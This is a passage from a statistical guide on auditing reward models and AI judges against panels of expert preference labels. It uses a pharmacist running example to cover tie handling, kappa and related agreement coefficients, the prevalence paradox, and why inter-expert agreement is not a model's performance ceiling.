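A panel with an even number of experts can split evenly. If two pharmacists judge all 100 pairs in the running example, they disagree on about 30. If the auditor breaks each split with a coin toss or gives half credit for it, Model A scores 72.4%, the same as against a single expert. If the auditor drops the split pairs, Model A scores 82.0%.

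The score matches the single-expert score because, when coin tosses break ties, the majority of two experts is no more likely than one expert to land on the popular answer. Likewise, the majority of four is no more likely to do so than the majority of three. Adding an expert to make an odd-sized panel even therefore doesn't improve the majority label, although it does make an average of individual scores more precise. Fixed rules such as "the first answer wins" are worse than coin tosses because they favour models that lean towards that position. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that experts disagreed 50.1% of the time in MultiPref, a public set of comparisons with two experts per pair, so a tie-breaking rule decided about half of the "majority" labels.

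Experts may also call ties themselves, some far more often than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgment, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Disagreements about whether to call a tie can outnumber disagreements about which option is better. In the study by Casu and colleagues, 63% of the annotators' disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice, and the rest were reversals.

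The usual remedy is to drop tied pairs, which makes every score look better. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of votes about the chatbots' first replies when ties were included, and the experts agreed with each other on 63%. Without ties, the figures were 85% and 81%. Part of the rise comes from chance, since a random guess is right a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. The rest probably comes from excluding close calls. Both rates rose by similar amounts, so GPT-4's lead over the human rate hardly changed.

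If an auditor drops the pairs a judge calls ties, different judges are scored on different pairs. Casu and colleagues had 600 human judgments, but the number on which both the judge and the annotator picked a side ranged from 278 to 382, depending on the judge. A judge that called ties on hard pairs would have been scored on an easier set. Dropping pairs based only on the human label avoids this. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did so when it checked two reward models against human preferences, so both models were scored on the same pairs. Its own model picked the human winner 71.5% to 87.5% of the time, depending on the subject. Those figures cover only pairs with a clear human winner, so they do not measure how the model behaves on close ones.

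Partial credit keeps tied pairs in the measure. For their main measure, Casu and colleagues gave full credit for a match, half for a tie against a definite choice, and none for a reversal. Before any correction for chance, this scoring favors a judge that always calls a tie over one that guesses. Their annotators called a tie on 23% of items, so a judge that always called a tie would earn 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.5, or 61.5%, while one that tossed a coin and never called a tie would earn 50%. *Ties Matter* (2023), which concerns automatic scores for translations, instead treats each pair as a three-way decision and reports ties separately, giving how many of the metric's ties were also human ties and how many of the human ties the metric found.

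Three-way scoring penalizes reward models because they almost never give two answers exactly the same score. In *IdeaReward* (2026), a project on judging research ideas, language models restricted to whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40% to 60% of comparisons, while the project's own reward models tied on about 1% or fewer. The auditor can count any score gap below a threshold as a tie, as *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) does when comparing model scores with experts' rankings of research reports. But the choice of threshold can inflate a model's accuracy, so the auditor should set it using other data. Requiring experts to choose one answer every time largely avoids the problem, because closely matched pairs will split the panel and individual scoring already handles splits.

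### Giving credit for the right degree of confidence

Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, although the gap is often informative. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests AI systems on rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, and an automated judge scores each attempt. The judge's preference matched the human choice 46.7% of the time, close to chance, when its scores for two attempts were less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when the gap was ten points or more.

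The auditor can score the model's Bradley-Terry probability, rather than just which answer it prefers, using the same logarithmic penalty as in training. Suppose 60% of pharmacists prefer the first of two answers. A model that gives that answer a 60% probability has an average penalty of 0.67 against individual pharmacists' choices, while a model that gives it 90% has an average penalty of 0.98. The first model scores better, though both have the same pairwise accuracy.

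This works only with individual labels. Against the majority of all pharmacists, the confident model's penalty is 0.11 and the modest model's is 0.51, so scoring against the majority label favors a model that predicts a consensus that doesn't exist. Giving credit equal to the probability the model placed on the expert's choice also wrongly favors the confident model, which averages 0.58 to the modest model's 0.52 even against individual pharmacists.

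Unlike accuracy, soft scoring also depends on the scale of the rewards. Li and colleagues divide their reward scores by the standard deviation before turning gaps into probabilities. If the standard deviation were 2, a gap of 2.2 would shrink to 1.1, and the preference probability would fall from 90% to 75%. They were building a ranking of chatbots, for which a common scale is useful. An auditor who wants to know whether a reward model's confidence is justified should leave the scores as they are, or adjust the scale using separate expert judgments and say so.

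### Splitting the results by how much people agree

Whichever reference label is used, a single accuracy figure combines pairs on which experts agree with pairs on which they disagree. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting the results by how far the human judges agreed. Their clearest demonstration used about 10,000 pairs of sentences, each with five human labels stating whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between these labels and those of Claude 3 Sonnet, an AI model.

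| Human agreement on the item | Share of items | Alpha among humans | Alpha between human and AI majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the AI seemed to agree with people slightly better than people agreed with one another. But on the items where everyone agreed, it matched the human label only 89% of the time. The overall comparison obscured those errors because the divided items lowered the agreement among people. Elangovan and colleagues showed in a simulation that even random labels can look good this way. When two people choose differently between two options, their agreement is zero, but a coin toss always matches one of them.

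The comparison in the unanimous row is somewhat unfair to the AI. Human agreement there is perfect because the researchers selected items on which all the experts agreed, and a new person would agree with them less often. In the running example, a fourth pharmacist would agree with three unanimous colleagues on only 82.9% of the pairs, below Model A's 86.8%. The useful figure is therefore the model's own score on unanimous items, though the gap between that score and 100% overstates the model's faults. The overstatement is smaller with five labels per item than with three.

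Their results on preferences between chatbot answers, which are closer to a reward-model audit, rest on much less data. Summed over three match-ups, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on about 40 of 51 unanimous pairs (78%) and 39 of 59 pairs where between 60% and 80% of people agreed (66%). In one match-up, GPT-4 agreed with the majority less often on unanimous pairs (8 of 14) than on divided ones (16 of 21). Samples this small can reveal little beyond a gross failure.

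For matters of taste, Elangovan and colleagues suggest a further measure that doesn't need a single correct label. They group the items by the most common human choice, then compare the mix of human labels in each group with the mix of AI labels. The measure, a form of Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two mixes are identical and grows as they diverge. An AI judge could match the human mix while giving the labels to the wrong items, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend using the measure alongside the split results.

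Splitting by agreement is most valuable where confident experts are likely to be right. Elangovan and colleagues single out medicine, where a model that contradicts firm and consistent human labels may have a serious defect. An auditor with a small panel can simply split the pairs by vote. *TASTE* (2026), in which five designers voted on AI-made graphics, recommends reporting accuracy separately for each vote split, so that results on three-to-two decisions are not mixed with results on unanimous ones. With three pharmacists in the running example, Model B scores higher than Model A on pairs that split two to one (66.0% to 64.2%) but lower on unanimous pairs (82.0% to 86.8%). The gap on unanimous pairs helps the auditor find Model B's real fault, the ten clear pairs on which it agrees with the crowd against nine pharmacists in ten. About seven of those ten pairs will be unanimous, so the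 auditor can read them one by one and see what the model got wrong.

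## What does correcting for chance add?

A coin toss would match a pharmacist on half of all answer pairs, so only the part of Model A's 72.4% above that level reflects skill. Chance-corrected agreement rescales a score so that 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. When experts must choose between two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is 50% for every model, so the rescaling can't change which model scores higher. It matters more when experts can call ties, when they tend to favour the answer in one position, or when they grade answers and most get the same grade.

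### Cohen's kappa from a table of counts

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known coefficient, kappa, in 1960. Suppose two pharmacists, X and Y, judge all 100 pairs in the running example, and a coin toss decides which answer appears on the left. Two pharmacists agree on 70% of these pairs, so the expected counts are:

| | Y picks left | Y picks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X picks left | 35 | 15 | 50 |
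| X picks right | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Cohen's chance level is how often X and Y would agree if their choices were unrelated but each still picked left as often as before. Both would pick left on 0.5 × 0.5 of the pairs and right on another 0.5 × 0.5, so they would agree half the time. Kappa is then:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

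The pharmacists have covered 40% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa is negative for judges who agree less often than chance.

When chance agreement is one half, the formula simplifies to twice the agreement minus one. Against a single pharmacist, Model A's 72.4% becomes 0.45 and Model B's 70.0% becomes 0.40, the same as one pharmacist against another. Against the majority of all pharmacists, Model A's 81% becomes 0.62 and Model B's 90% becomes 0.80. Model B therefore still leads against the majority and trails against a single pharmacist. The correction doubles both the gap between the models and its margin of error, so it doesn't make a small lead any more convincing.

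The rule holds for Cohen's kappa even if only one of the two judges picks left half the time. If X picks left on half the pairs and Y on 70%, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3, which is still one half. A reward model scores each answer without seeing its position, so when the answers are in random order it picks left about half the time, whatever the experts' habits. In a sample of 100 pairs it might pick left 45 or 55 times by luck, but this barely changes kappa.

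The rule can fail because of the order in which a data file lists the answers. Preference datasets often list the chosen answer before the rejected one. Suppose the file for the running example lists the crowd's preferred answer first on every pair, and the auditor computes kappa from the labels "first" and "second". Model B then always picks "first" and a pharmacist picks it 70% of the time, so chance agreement is 70%. Kappa falls from 0.40 to 0, even though the judgments are the same. The auditor can avoid this by computing kappa from randomly assigned positions, or by doubling the accuracy and subtracting one.

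### Coefficients for larger and incomplete panels

Cohen's kappa compares two judges on items both have judged. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, explains that the alternatives differ in how they estimate chance agreement and in what data they accept.

| Coefficient | Basis of the chance estimate | Judges | Missing judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each judge's own share of each label | Two | Not allowed |
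| Scott's pi | The two judges' pooled shares | Two | Not allowed |
| Fleiss' kappa | All judges' pooled shares | Any number | Different judges can take different items, but every item needs the same number of judgments |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled shares, with a small-sample adjustment | Any number | Allowed |
| Gwet's AC1 | Pooled shares, with a lower chance level when one label dominates | Any number | Allowed |

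If the judges use two labels equally often, chance agreement is one half under all five coefficients, except for a small adjustment in alpha. With two pharmacists and 100 pairs, that adjustment would raise alpha from 0.400 to 0.403.

Fleiss' kappa suits a panel whose members share the work evenly. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, which equals 2 × 0.714 − 1. The average Cohen's kappa over pairs of experts was slightly lower, at 0.412, perhaps because a plain average weights every pair of experts equally, however few reports they both judged.

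Krippendorff's alpha is the natural choice if some answer pairs have five judgments and others only two. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and each answer pair counts in proportion to its number of judgments. Suppose five pharmacists split four to one on one answer pair, so that 40% of the pairings of those pharmacists disagree, and two pharmacists agree on another. The observed disagreement is (5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0) / 7, or 29%. Answer pairs with a single judgment are excluded because they have no second judgment to compare it with.

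Neither coefficient can correct for experts who choose what to skip. If pharmacists leave out the questions they find hardest, the remaining judgments will show more agreement than the full set would. The auditor should assign the pairs at random and record any refusals.

### Ties, positions and dominant grades

Allowing ties lowers the agreement expected by chance, from a half to a third if judges use "left", "right" and, when allowed, "tie" equally often. On that assumption, correcting for chance turns GPT-4's agreement with human experts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* from 66% into 0.49 with ties, and from 85% into 0.70 without them. The gap between the results with and without ties remains after the correction, so the difference in chance agreement can't explain all of it.

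Judges rarely call ties at the same rate. *IdeaReward* found that its reward models gave equal or nearly equal scores on fewer than 8% of comparisons. Suppose experts call a tie on 20% of pairs, and a reward model never does but matches all their definite choices. The model then agrees with the experts 80% of the time. If the definite choices are evenly divided, chance agreement is 40% and kappa is 0.67, which falls short of 1 only because of the ties.

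A preference for one position can also produce agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators picked the first of two options between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. Some of this tendency may reflect real differences in quality, but two experts who both favor the first option will sometimes agree because of its position. The table shows the effect on two experts who agree on 70% of pairs.

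| How often each expert picks left | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 65% and 65% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 65% and 35% | 0.45 | 0.40 |

When the experts lean the same way, both coefficients fall. When they lean in opposite directions, Cohen's kappa rises above 0.40, because the agreement expected by chance falls while the observed agreement stays at 70%. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows more generally that, at equal agreement, judges with different label shares get a higher kappa than judges with similar ones. An auditor probably doesn't want a panel to look more reliable because its members have opposite biases, which is a reason to prefer a coefficient based on pooled shares.

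The correction has its largest effect on graded labels when one grade dominates. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Four AI judges labelled 1,139 attempted answers. One label recorded whether the legal passages supplied with the question fully supported, partly supported, failed to support or contradicted the answer.

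| What the AI judges decided | Chance agreement | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the passages support the answer | 74.7% | 84.3% | 0.38 |
| Whether the answer is legally correct | 74.7% | 94.2% | 0.77 |
| Whether the answer is complete | 69.4% | 91.5% | 0.72 |

The label "fully supported" went to 86% of the answers. Two judges who each assigned it that often at random would both choose it 74% of the time (0.86²). The rarer labels add a little more chance agreement, so the judges' 84.3% agreement is only 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

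Franzone and colleagues attribute the low kappa to this dominant label, which explains only part of it. Correctness had equally high chance agreement but twice the kappa. The judges disagreed on 15.7% of the support labels and only 5.8% of the correctness labels, so support was harder to judge consistently.

The difficulty carried over into the benchmark's preference pairs. The researchers ranked answers first by whether the AI had rightly attempted or declined the question, which decided 957 of the 1,220 pairs. Support, correctness and completeness decided the other 263. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the other AI judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer. But the figure was 99.8% for pairs decided by the first criterion, which implies only about 62% for the rest. Most of the pairs that changed presumably became ties, since only 15 reversed. These results show how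 consistent AI models were with each other, and lawyers might have labelled the answers differently.

### The prevalence paradox

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to more extreme cases, in which judges agree on almost everything and kappa is close to zero. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example with 125 cases and two labels. Suppose the labels are "safe" and "unsafe":

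| | Expert B: safe | Expert B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: safe | 118 | 5 |
| Expert A: unsafe | 2 | 0 |

The experts agree on 94.4% of cases. But 97.2% of their labels are "safe", so chance agreement is 94.6% and Scott's pi is −0.03.

Gwet considers this result plainly wrong and attributes it to the way chance agreement is estimated. Suppose two experts each label 90% of safe answers and 90% of unsafe answers correctly, and make their errors independently. They agree 82% of the time, whatever share of the answers is safe. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the answers are safe but only 0.25 if 95% are, even though the experts are equally accurate in both cases.

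There is also a good case for the low kappa value. Experts A and B flagged seven answers as unsafe between them but never flagged the same one. If the audit exists to find unsafe answers, their 94.4% agreement is no evidence that they can do so, because raw agreement mostly reflects how common safe answers are. Kappa better reflects whether the experts can tell safe and unsafe answers apart.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare several proposed remedies. Applied to Gwet's 125 cases, they give very different results:

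| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Scott's pi | −0.03 |
| Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) | 0.89 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 |
| Bangdiwala's B | 0.94 |
| Agreement on "safe" | 0.97 |
| Agreement on "unsafe" | 0 |

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement on each label separately. For "safe", this is twice the number of cases on which both experts chose it, divided by the total number of times they chose it, or 236 / 243. For "unsafe", it is 0 / 7. These figures are probably the most useful in the table, because they show the auditor which label the experts fail to agree on.

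PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it contains no information beyond the raw agreement. It equals ordinary kappa for a balanced forced choice, but for skewed labels it still sets chance agreement at one half, regardless of how the experts used the labels. Bangdiwala's B squares the two counts of agreement and compares them with the products of the experts' totals for each label. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend it because it responds less than kappa to uneven labels, but here it is almost identical to the raw agreement and does not reveal the problem with unsafe answers.

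AC1 defines chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that experts are certain about some cases and guess at random between the two labels on the rest, and that a random guess produces agreement half the time. He estimates how often they guess from how evenly they use the labels. If p is the pooled share of "safe" labels, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when one label dominates. Chance agreement is half of that, 2p(1 − p), or only 5.4% for the 125 cases.

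Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2p(1 − p) is how often two independent judges with the same label shares would *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as labels become more uneven, while kappa falls. In their example, two judges each call 90% of cases positive, so they must agree on at least 80% of cases. At that minimum, kappa is −0.11 but AC1 is 0.76. Gwet also argues that AC1 is less biased than kappa, but Vach and Gerke reply that he measured bias against a true value defined by his own coin-tossing model.

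Mathematics alone can't settle the dispute. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes chance agreement directly, and that every estimate of it depends on a model of how people would assign labels without real agreement. The paper also cites simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from sample to sample, which is an advantage when there are few cases. But AC1 estimates a different quantity, so its stability doesn't make it a correction of kappa.

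Researchers who test AI judges have responded in different ways. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because its validation sets are skewed on purpose, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. All three can be high when judges fail on the rare label, so agreement on that label should be reported too. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that chance correction is irrelevant when the right answers are known, and recommends averaging a judge's accuracy on each label. If Expert B's labels in Gwet's example were all correct, Expert A would be right on 98% of safe answers and none of the unsafe ones, for an average of 49%, slightly below the 50% that a judge would get by calling everything safe.

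Correcting for chance suits a question whose answer the auditor can look up, such as one about drug interactions, but not a question where expert judgment is the only guide. It also changes little in a pairwise audit with random positions, because "left" and "right" are equally common and plain accuracy already weights them equally.

### Why a kappa needs its own context

Many papers translate kappa into words using bands that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists them, and notes that Landis and Koch themselves acknowledged that they were arbitrary. For a balanced forced choice, each band is just a range of accuracies:

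| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | 50% to 60% |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | About 60% to 70% |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | About 70% to 80% |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | About 80% to 90% |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | About 90% to 100% |

Against a single pharmacist, Model A's agreement is "moderate" and Model B's is "fair", although the two are only 2.4 percentage points apart and happen to fall on either side of a boundary. These labels also don't account for how much the experts disagree. In the running example, even a model that always picked the more popular answer would reach only 0.56, which is still "moderate". On a panel whose members agree 95% of the time, a model with 90% accuracy would have "substantial" agreement, yet it would disagree with an expert twice as often as another expert does. The labels also don't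 show that all of Model B's errors are on clear pairs.

The label for a level of agreement can also depend on the coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which concerns diagnoses of personality disorders, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same set of clinicians' ratings. Under Landis and Koch's bands, agreement is therefore "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply the bands to AC1, since Landis and Koch devised them for kappa and AC1 is usually higher.

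Kappas from different datasets are also hard to compare, because they can differ even when the raters agree equally often. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* describes two rheumatologists deciding whether 46 radiographs show that a disease has progressed. In two versions of the example, they agree on 38 of the 46, or 82.6%. When they report progression in 37% of cases, kappa is 0.63. When they report it in 80%, kappa is only about 0.45, assuming that both report it about equally often. Someone who saw only the kappas might conclude that the second set of readings was much less reliable.

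An auditor comparing two sets of medical answers could also mistake a lower kappa for worse judgment. If experts call 95% of one set safe and 60% of the other, the first set's kappa may be lower because of its mix of answers. *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic* (Flight and Julious, 2015) recommends interpreting each kappa in the context of its data and reporting other measures beside it, including raw agreement and the highest kappa that the label totals allow.

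Balanced forced choices avoid this problem. In the study of research reports, Fleiss' kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. If left and right were equally common in both, these correspond to raw agreement of about 75% and 67%, so the experts did agree more about law. But a model with a kappa of 0.40 on legal reports isn't necessarily better than one with 0.35 on arts reports, because the arts experts agreed less with each other, which limits how well any model can agree with them. Comparisons are safer when the model and the experts judge the same pairs, as they do in methods that express a model's kappa as a z-score relative to the experts' own.

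## What is the highest score any model could reach?

A model can agree with an expert more often than a second expert does, because the second expert sometimes picks the less popular answer and a good model doesn't have to. In the running example, two pharmacists agree on only 70% of pairs, but the best possible model would match a single pharmacist 78% of the time. Researchers nevertheless often treat inter-expert agreement as the highest score a model could reach. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* calls its experts' 71.4% agreement "a practical upper bound" for preference models. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a project on training image generators, describes agreement between annotators as a "practical human reference ceiling".

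### Why a model can beat inter-expert agreement

Let q be the share of experts who prefer the first of two answers. Two randomly chosen experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², since they can both pick the first answer or both pick the second. A reward model makes the same choice whichever expert it is scored against, so it scores highest by choosing the answer that more experts prefer. It then matches a random expert with probability max(q, 1 − q).

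| | Clear pairs | Contested pairs | All 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 82% | 52% | 70% |
| The best possible model agrees with an expert | 90% | 60% | 78% |

The relationship is simpler in terms of kappa. Let d = 2q − 1, the first answer's lead among experts. It is 0 for an even split, 0.2 for a 60 to 40 split and 0.8 for a 90 to 10 split, and it is negative if more experts prefer the second answer. Substituting d for q gives:

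q² + (1 − q)² = (1 + d²) / 2

max(q, 1 − q) = (1 + |d|) / 2

Since kappa is twice the agreement minus one here, averaging over pairs gives:

inter-expert kappa = mean of d²

ceiling kappa = mean of |d|

In the running example, inter-expert kappa is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.40, and the ceiling is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

An auditor who knows only the inter-expert kappa can still set limits on the ceiling. Since |d| is never more than 1, squaring it can't make it larger, so the ceiling is at least as high as the inter-expert kappa. And since the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, the ceiling is at most the square root of the inter-expert kappa:

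inter-expert kappa ≤ ceiling kappa ≤ √(inter-expert kappa)

For the pharmacists, inter-expert agreement is 0.40, the ceiling is 0.56 and the upper limit is 0.63, which correspond to accuracies of 70%, 78% and 81.6%. The ceiling equals inter-expert agreement only if experts are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. It reaches the upper limit only if the majority is the same size on every pair, here about 82 to 18.

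The derivation assumes that experts are random draws from one population and judge each pair independently. If one pharmacist copied another, they would agree on every pair and the formula would put the ceiling at 100%, even though the best model would still match a newly recruited pharmacist only 78% of the time. If all the pharmacists trained at the same hospital, the ceiling applies to pharmacists from that hospital and may be too high or too low for the profession.

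The ceiling applies only to models that don't know which expert they will be scored against. If 60% of pharmacists always prefer one answer and 40% always prefer the other, a model that knew each pharmacist's views could match all of them.

The ceiling is an average, so a model can beat it by luck. The best possible model would average 78% when scored against one pharmacist on the 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so a score of 82% would be consistent with that ceiling.

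### What happens when a model lacks information

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test the common claim that agreement between annotators limits how well a model can score. They gave each case a number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Two simulated annotators each labelled the case positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so labels for cases near zero were almost random. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and both labelled the same 100 test cases. They then trained a simple statistical model on the training labels.

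Over 100 runs, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's kappa with the annotators was about 0.35. For this setup, the formulas above give an inter-annotator kappa of 0.17 and a ceiling of 0.35. The model therefore did about as well as any model could, even though its training labels came from annotators who barely agreed.

In a second experiment, the annotators also used a number hidden from the model, which had a quarter or half as much influence on their labels as x. Richie and colleagues varied how consistent the annotators were and how much they differed in strictness. The model still beat inter-annotator agreement in 17 of the 18 settings with hidden information. In the exception, the hidden number had half as much influence as x, and the annotators were the most consistent and equally strict. Such annotators make few random errors, so the model gained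 little by avoiding them and lost more by not having the hidden number.

The model had an advantage partly because it was more consistent than the annotators. When the researchers made its choices as random as theirs, it won in only 11 of the 18 settings. It also benefited when the two annotators differed in strictness, because it learned a standard between theirs and so agreed with each annotator more often than they agreed with each other.

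If a reward model scores below inter-expert agreement, disagreement among the experts can't fully explain the shortfall, because the ceiling is at least as high as their agreement. The model could easily lack information that the experts use, such as a recent drug warning.

The simulations are very simple, but Richie and colleagues also describe real cases. In 2017, Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Bretonnel Cohen found 20 systems, described in six papers, that had beaten inter-annotator agreement. The false ceiling can also waste money. Felix Hill and colleagues built a new word-similarity test in 2015, partly because models had reached inter-annotator agreement on the existing ones. The older tests might still have separated better models from worse ones.

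### Each reference label has its own ceiling

The 78% ceiling applies only to scores against one expert at a time. A majority vote is less noisy and so easier to predict. A perfect model always picks the answer that most of the profession prefers. In the running example, it would score 84.2% against the majority of three pharmacists and 100% against the majority of all pharmacists.

For a majority of three, the ceiling kappa is the mean of (3|d| − |d|³) / 2. This roughly corrects the claim about research reports, whose final labels were majority votes of at least three experts. The experts' 71.4% agreement is consistent with a ceiling from 71.4% to about 92% against a majority of three. A model's score of 80% on those labels would therefore exceed the supposed upper bound but would not be suspicious.

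The judge's score depended on the reference label in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), in which four people and an automated judge rated 168 images. The human raters had an average kappa of 0.531 with one another. The judge's kappa was between 0.532 and 0.581 with each of them, but 0.729 with their majority label. To compare these results, we would need to know how high a perfect judge would have scored on each label.

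### Ceilings for graded scores

The square root in the upper limit also appears in a much older result. In 1904, Charles Spearman showed how random error weakens the correlation between two measurements:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

A perfect model makes no random errors, so its reliability is 1, and its true correlation with what the experts are trying to measure is also 1. Its observed correlation with the experts' ratings is therefore the square root of the ratings' reliability.

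For choices between two answers in random order, inter-expert kappa is the reliability of a single expert's choice. If a model reported the exact lead d for every pair, its output would correlate at √0.40, or 0.63, with a random pharmacist's choices (coded as 1 and −1). A model that has to pick one answer can't convey the size of the lead, so its correlation can reach only 0.56. Spearman's formula therefore gives the upper limit from the previous derivation, and overstates the ceiling for pairwise accuracy unless every pair is equally contested.

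Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, applied the same idea to essays, where the reference label is often the average of two raters' marks. The usual measure is a weighted kappa that penalises large differences in marks more than small ones. Uto simulated 1,000 essays marked from 0 to 10, with independent rater errors that had a standard deviation of two marks:

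| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| One rater against the other | 0.68 |
| A model as error-prone as one rater, against the raters' average (estimated) | 0.75 |
| A perfect model against the raters' average (estimated) | 0.90 |
| A perfect model against the raters' average (actual) | 0.89 |

The estimated score for a perfect model is the square root of the average's reliability, and it was within 0.02 of the actual value at every noise level tested. Uto calls the 0.75 a "human-like ceiling", but it is a target for a model meant to replace one rater, and a more accurate model could exceed it. Agreement between the two raters was even lower and fell further below the true ceiling as their errors grew.

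Spearman's correction can make scores against different labels comparable. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared predictions of how safe street images look with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.125 with individual ratings and 0.262 with each image's average rating. The reliability of a single rating was 0.138, which implies a ceiling of 0.37 for individual ratings and 0.74 for an average of about 7.4 ratings. The predictions therefore reached about 34% of the ceiling for individual ratings and 36% for averages, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from the less noisy label.

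Real datasets often have more ratings for some items than for others, and people disagree more about some items. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, allows for both. Let V be the variance of the items' average ratings. Let N be the part of V that comes from disagreement, which Cumlin estimates by dividing the variance of each item's ratings by the number of ratings and averaging over items. Then:

correlation ceiling = √((V − N) / V)

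The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two independent panels' average ratings. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters in four datasets into random halves. For film ratings, the method predicted a correlation of 0.734 between the halves, and the actual figure was 0.728. The prediction was less accurate for one set of speech-quality ratings, at 0.258 compared with an actual 0.297. Cumlin recommends using at least 50 items with three ratings each.

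A separate ceiling for each type of item can help explain why a model scores poorly on some types. In Cumlin's example, a speech-quality model had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings overall, but only 0.62 on clean recordings (ceiling 0.82) and 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion (ceiling 0.70). Unreliable ratings therefore explained part of the drop, but the model itself also had trouble with bursts of distortion. A hospital could make the same comparison across types of medication question.

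### A shortcut that assumes equal noise

Some researchers estimate the ceiling by assuming that every expert has the same chance r of finding the right answer on every pair. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, used this method for an automated system that scores travel plans. They had 203 travel experts judge 1,468 pairs of plans, with three experts per pair. With K possible labels, and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, two experts agree with probability:

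agreement = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1)

For two labels, solving this equation gives r = (1 + √kappa) / 2, the upper limit derived above. In the running example, this formula gives 81.6%, which is 3.6 points above the true ceiling because pharmacists are much more divided on contested pairs than on clear ones.

Qu and colleagues used three labels because their experts could also decline to pick a winner. The experts agreed 71.69% of the time, which gives r = 0.839. Their system matched the experts' majority label on 60.29% of pairs, from which they estimated that it agreed with the right answers 68.9% of the time. They divided this estimate by 0.839 and concluded that the system had reached 82.1% of the "human reliability ceiling".

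But 0.839 is the estimated accuracy of a typical expert. A model can be more accurate than that, and a perfect model would score 119% on this scale. The conversion also assumes that the 60.29% measures agreement with a single expert, when it measures agreement with a majority of three.

These problems make the system look much better than it probably is. It was tested only on pairs with a clear majority winner and almost never predicted a tie, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. If we treat the experts' judgments as two-way choices and keep the equal-noise assumption, a perfect model would match the majority of three experts on about 92% of pairs. The system's 10-point lead over chance would then be only about a quarter of the possible 42 points. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the experts' option not to choose.

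Qu and colleagues checked their assumption of equal noise, but the check was almost certain to succeed. Under that assumption, all three experts should agree on 59.4% of pairs, and they actually agreed on 59.0%. With three experts, this share depends almost entirely on how often any two of them agree, whether or not the noise is equal. The only other factor is how often all three choose different labels, which was rare.

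### Estimating the ceiling from a few experts

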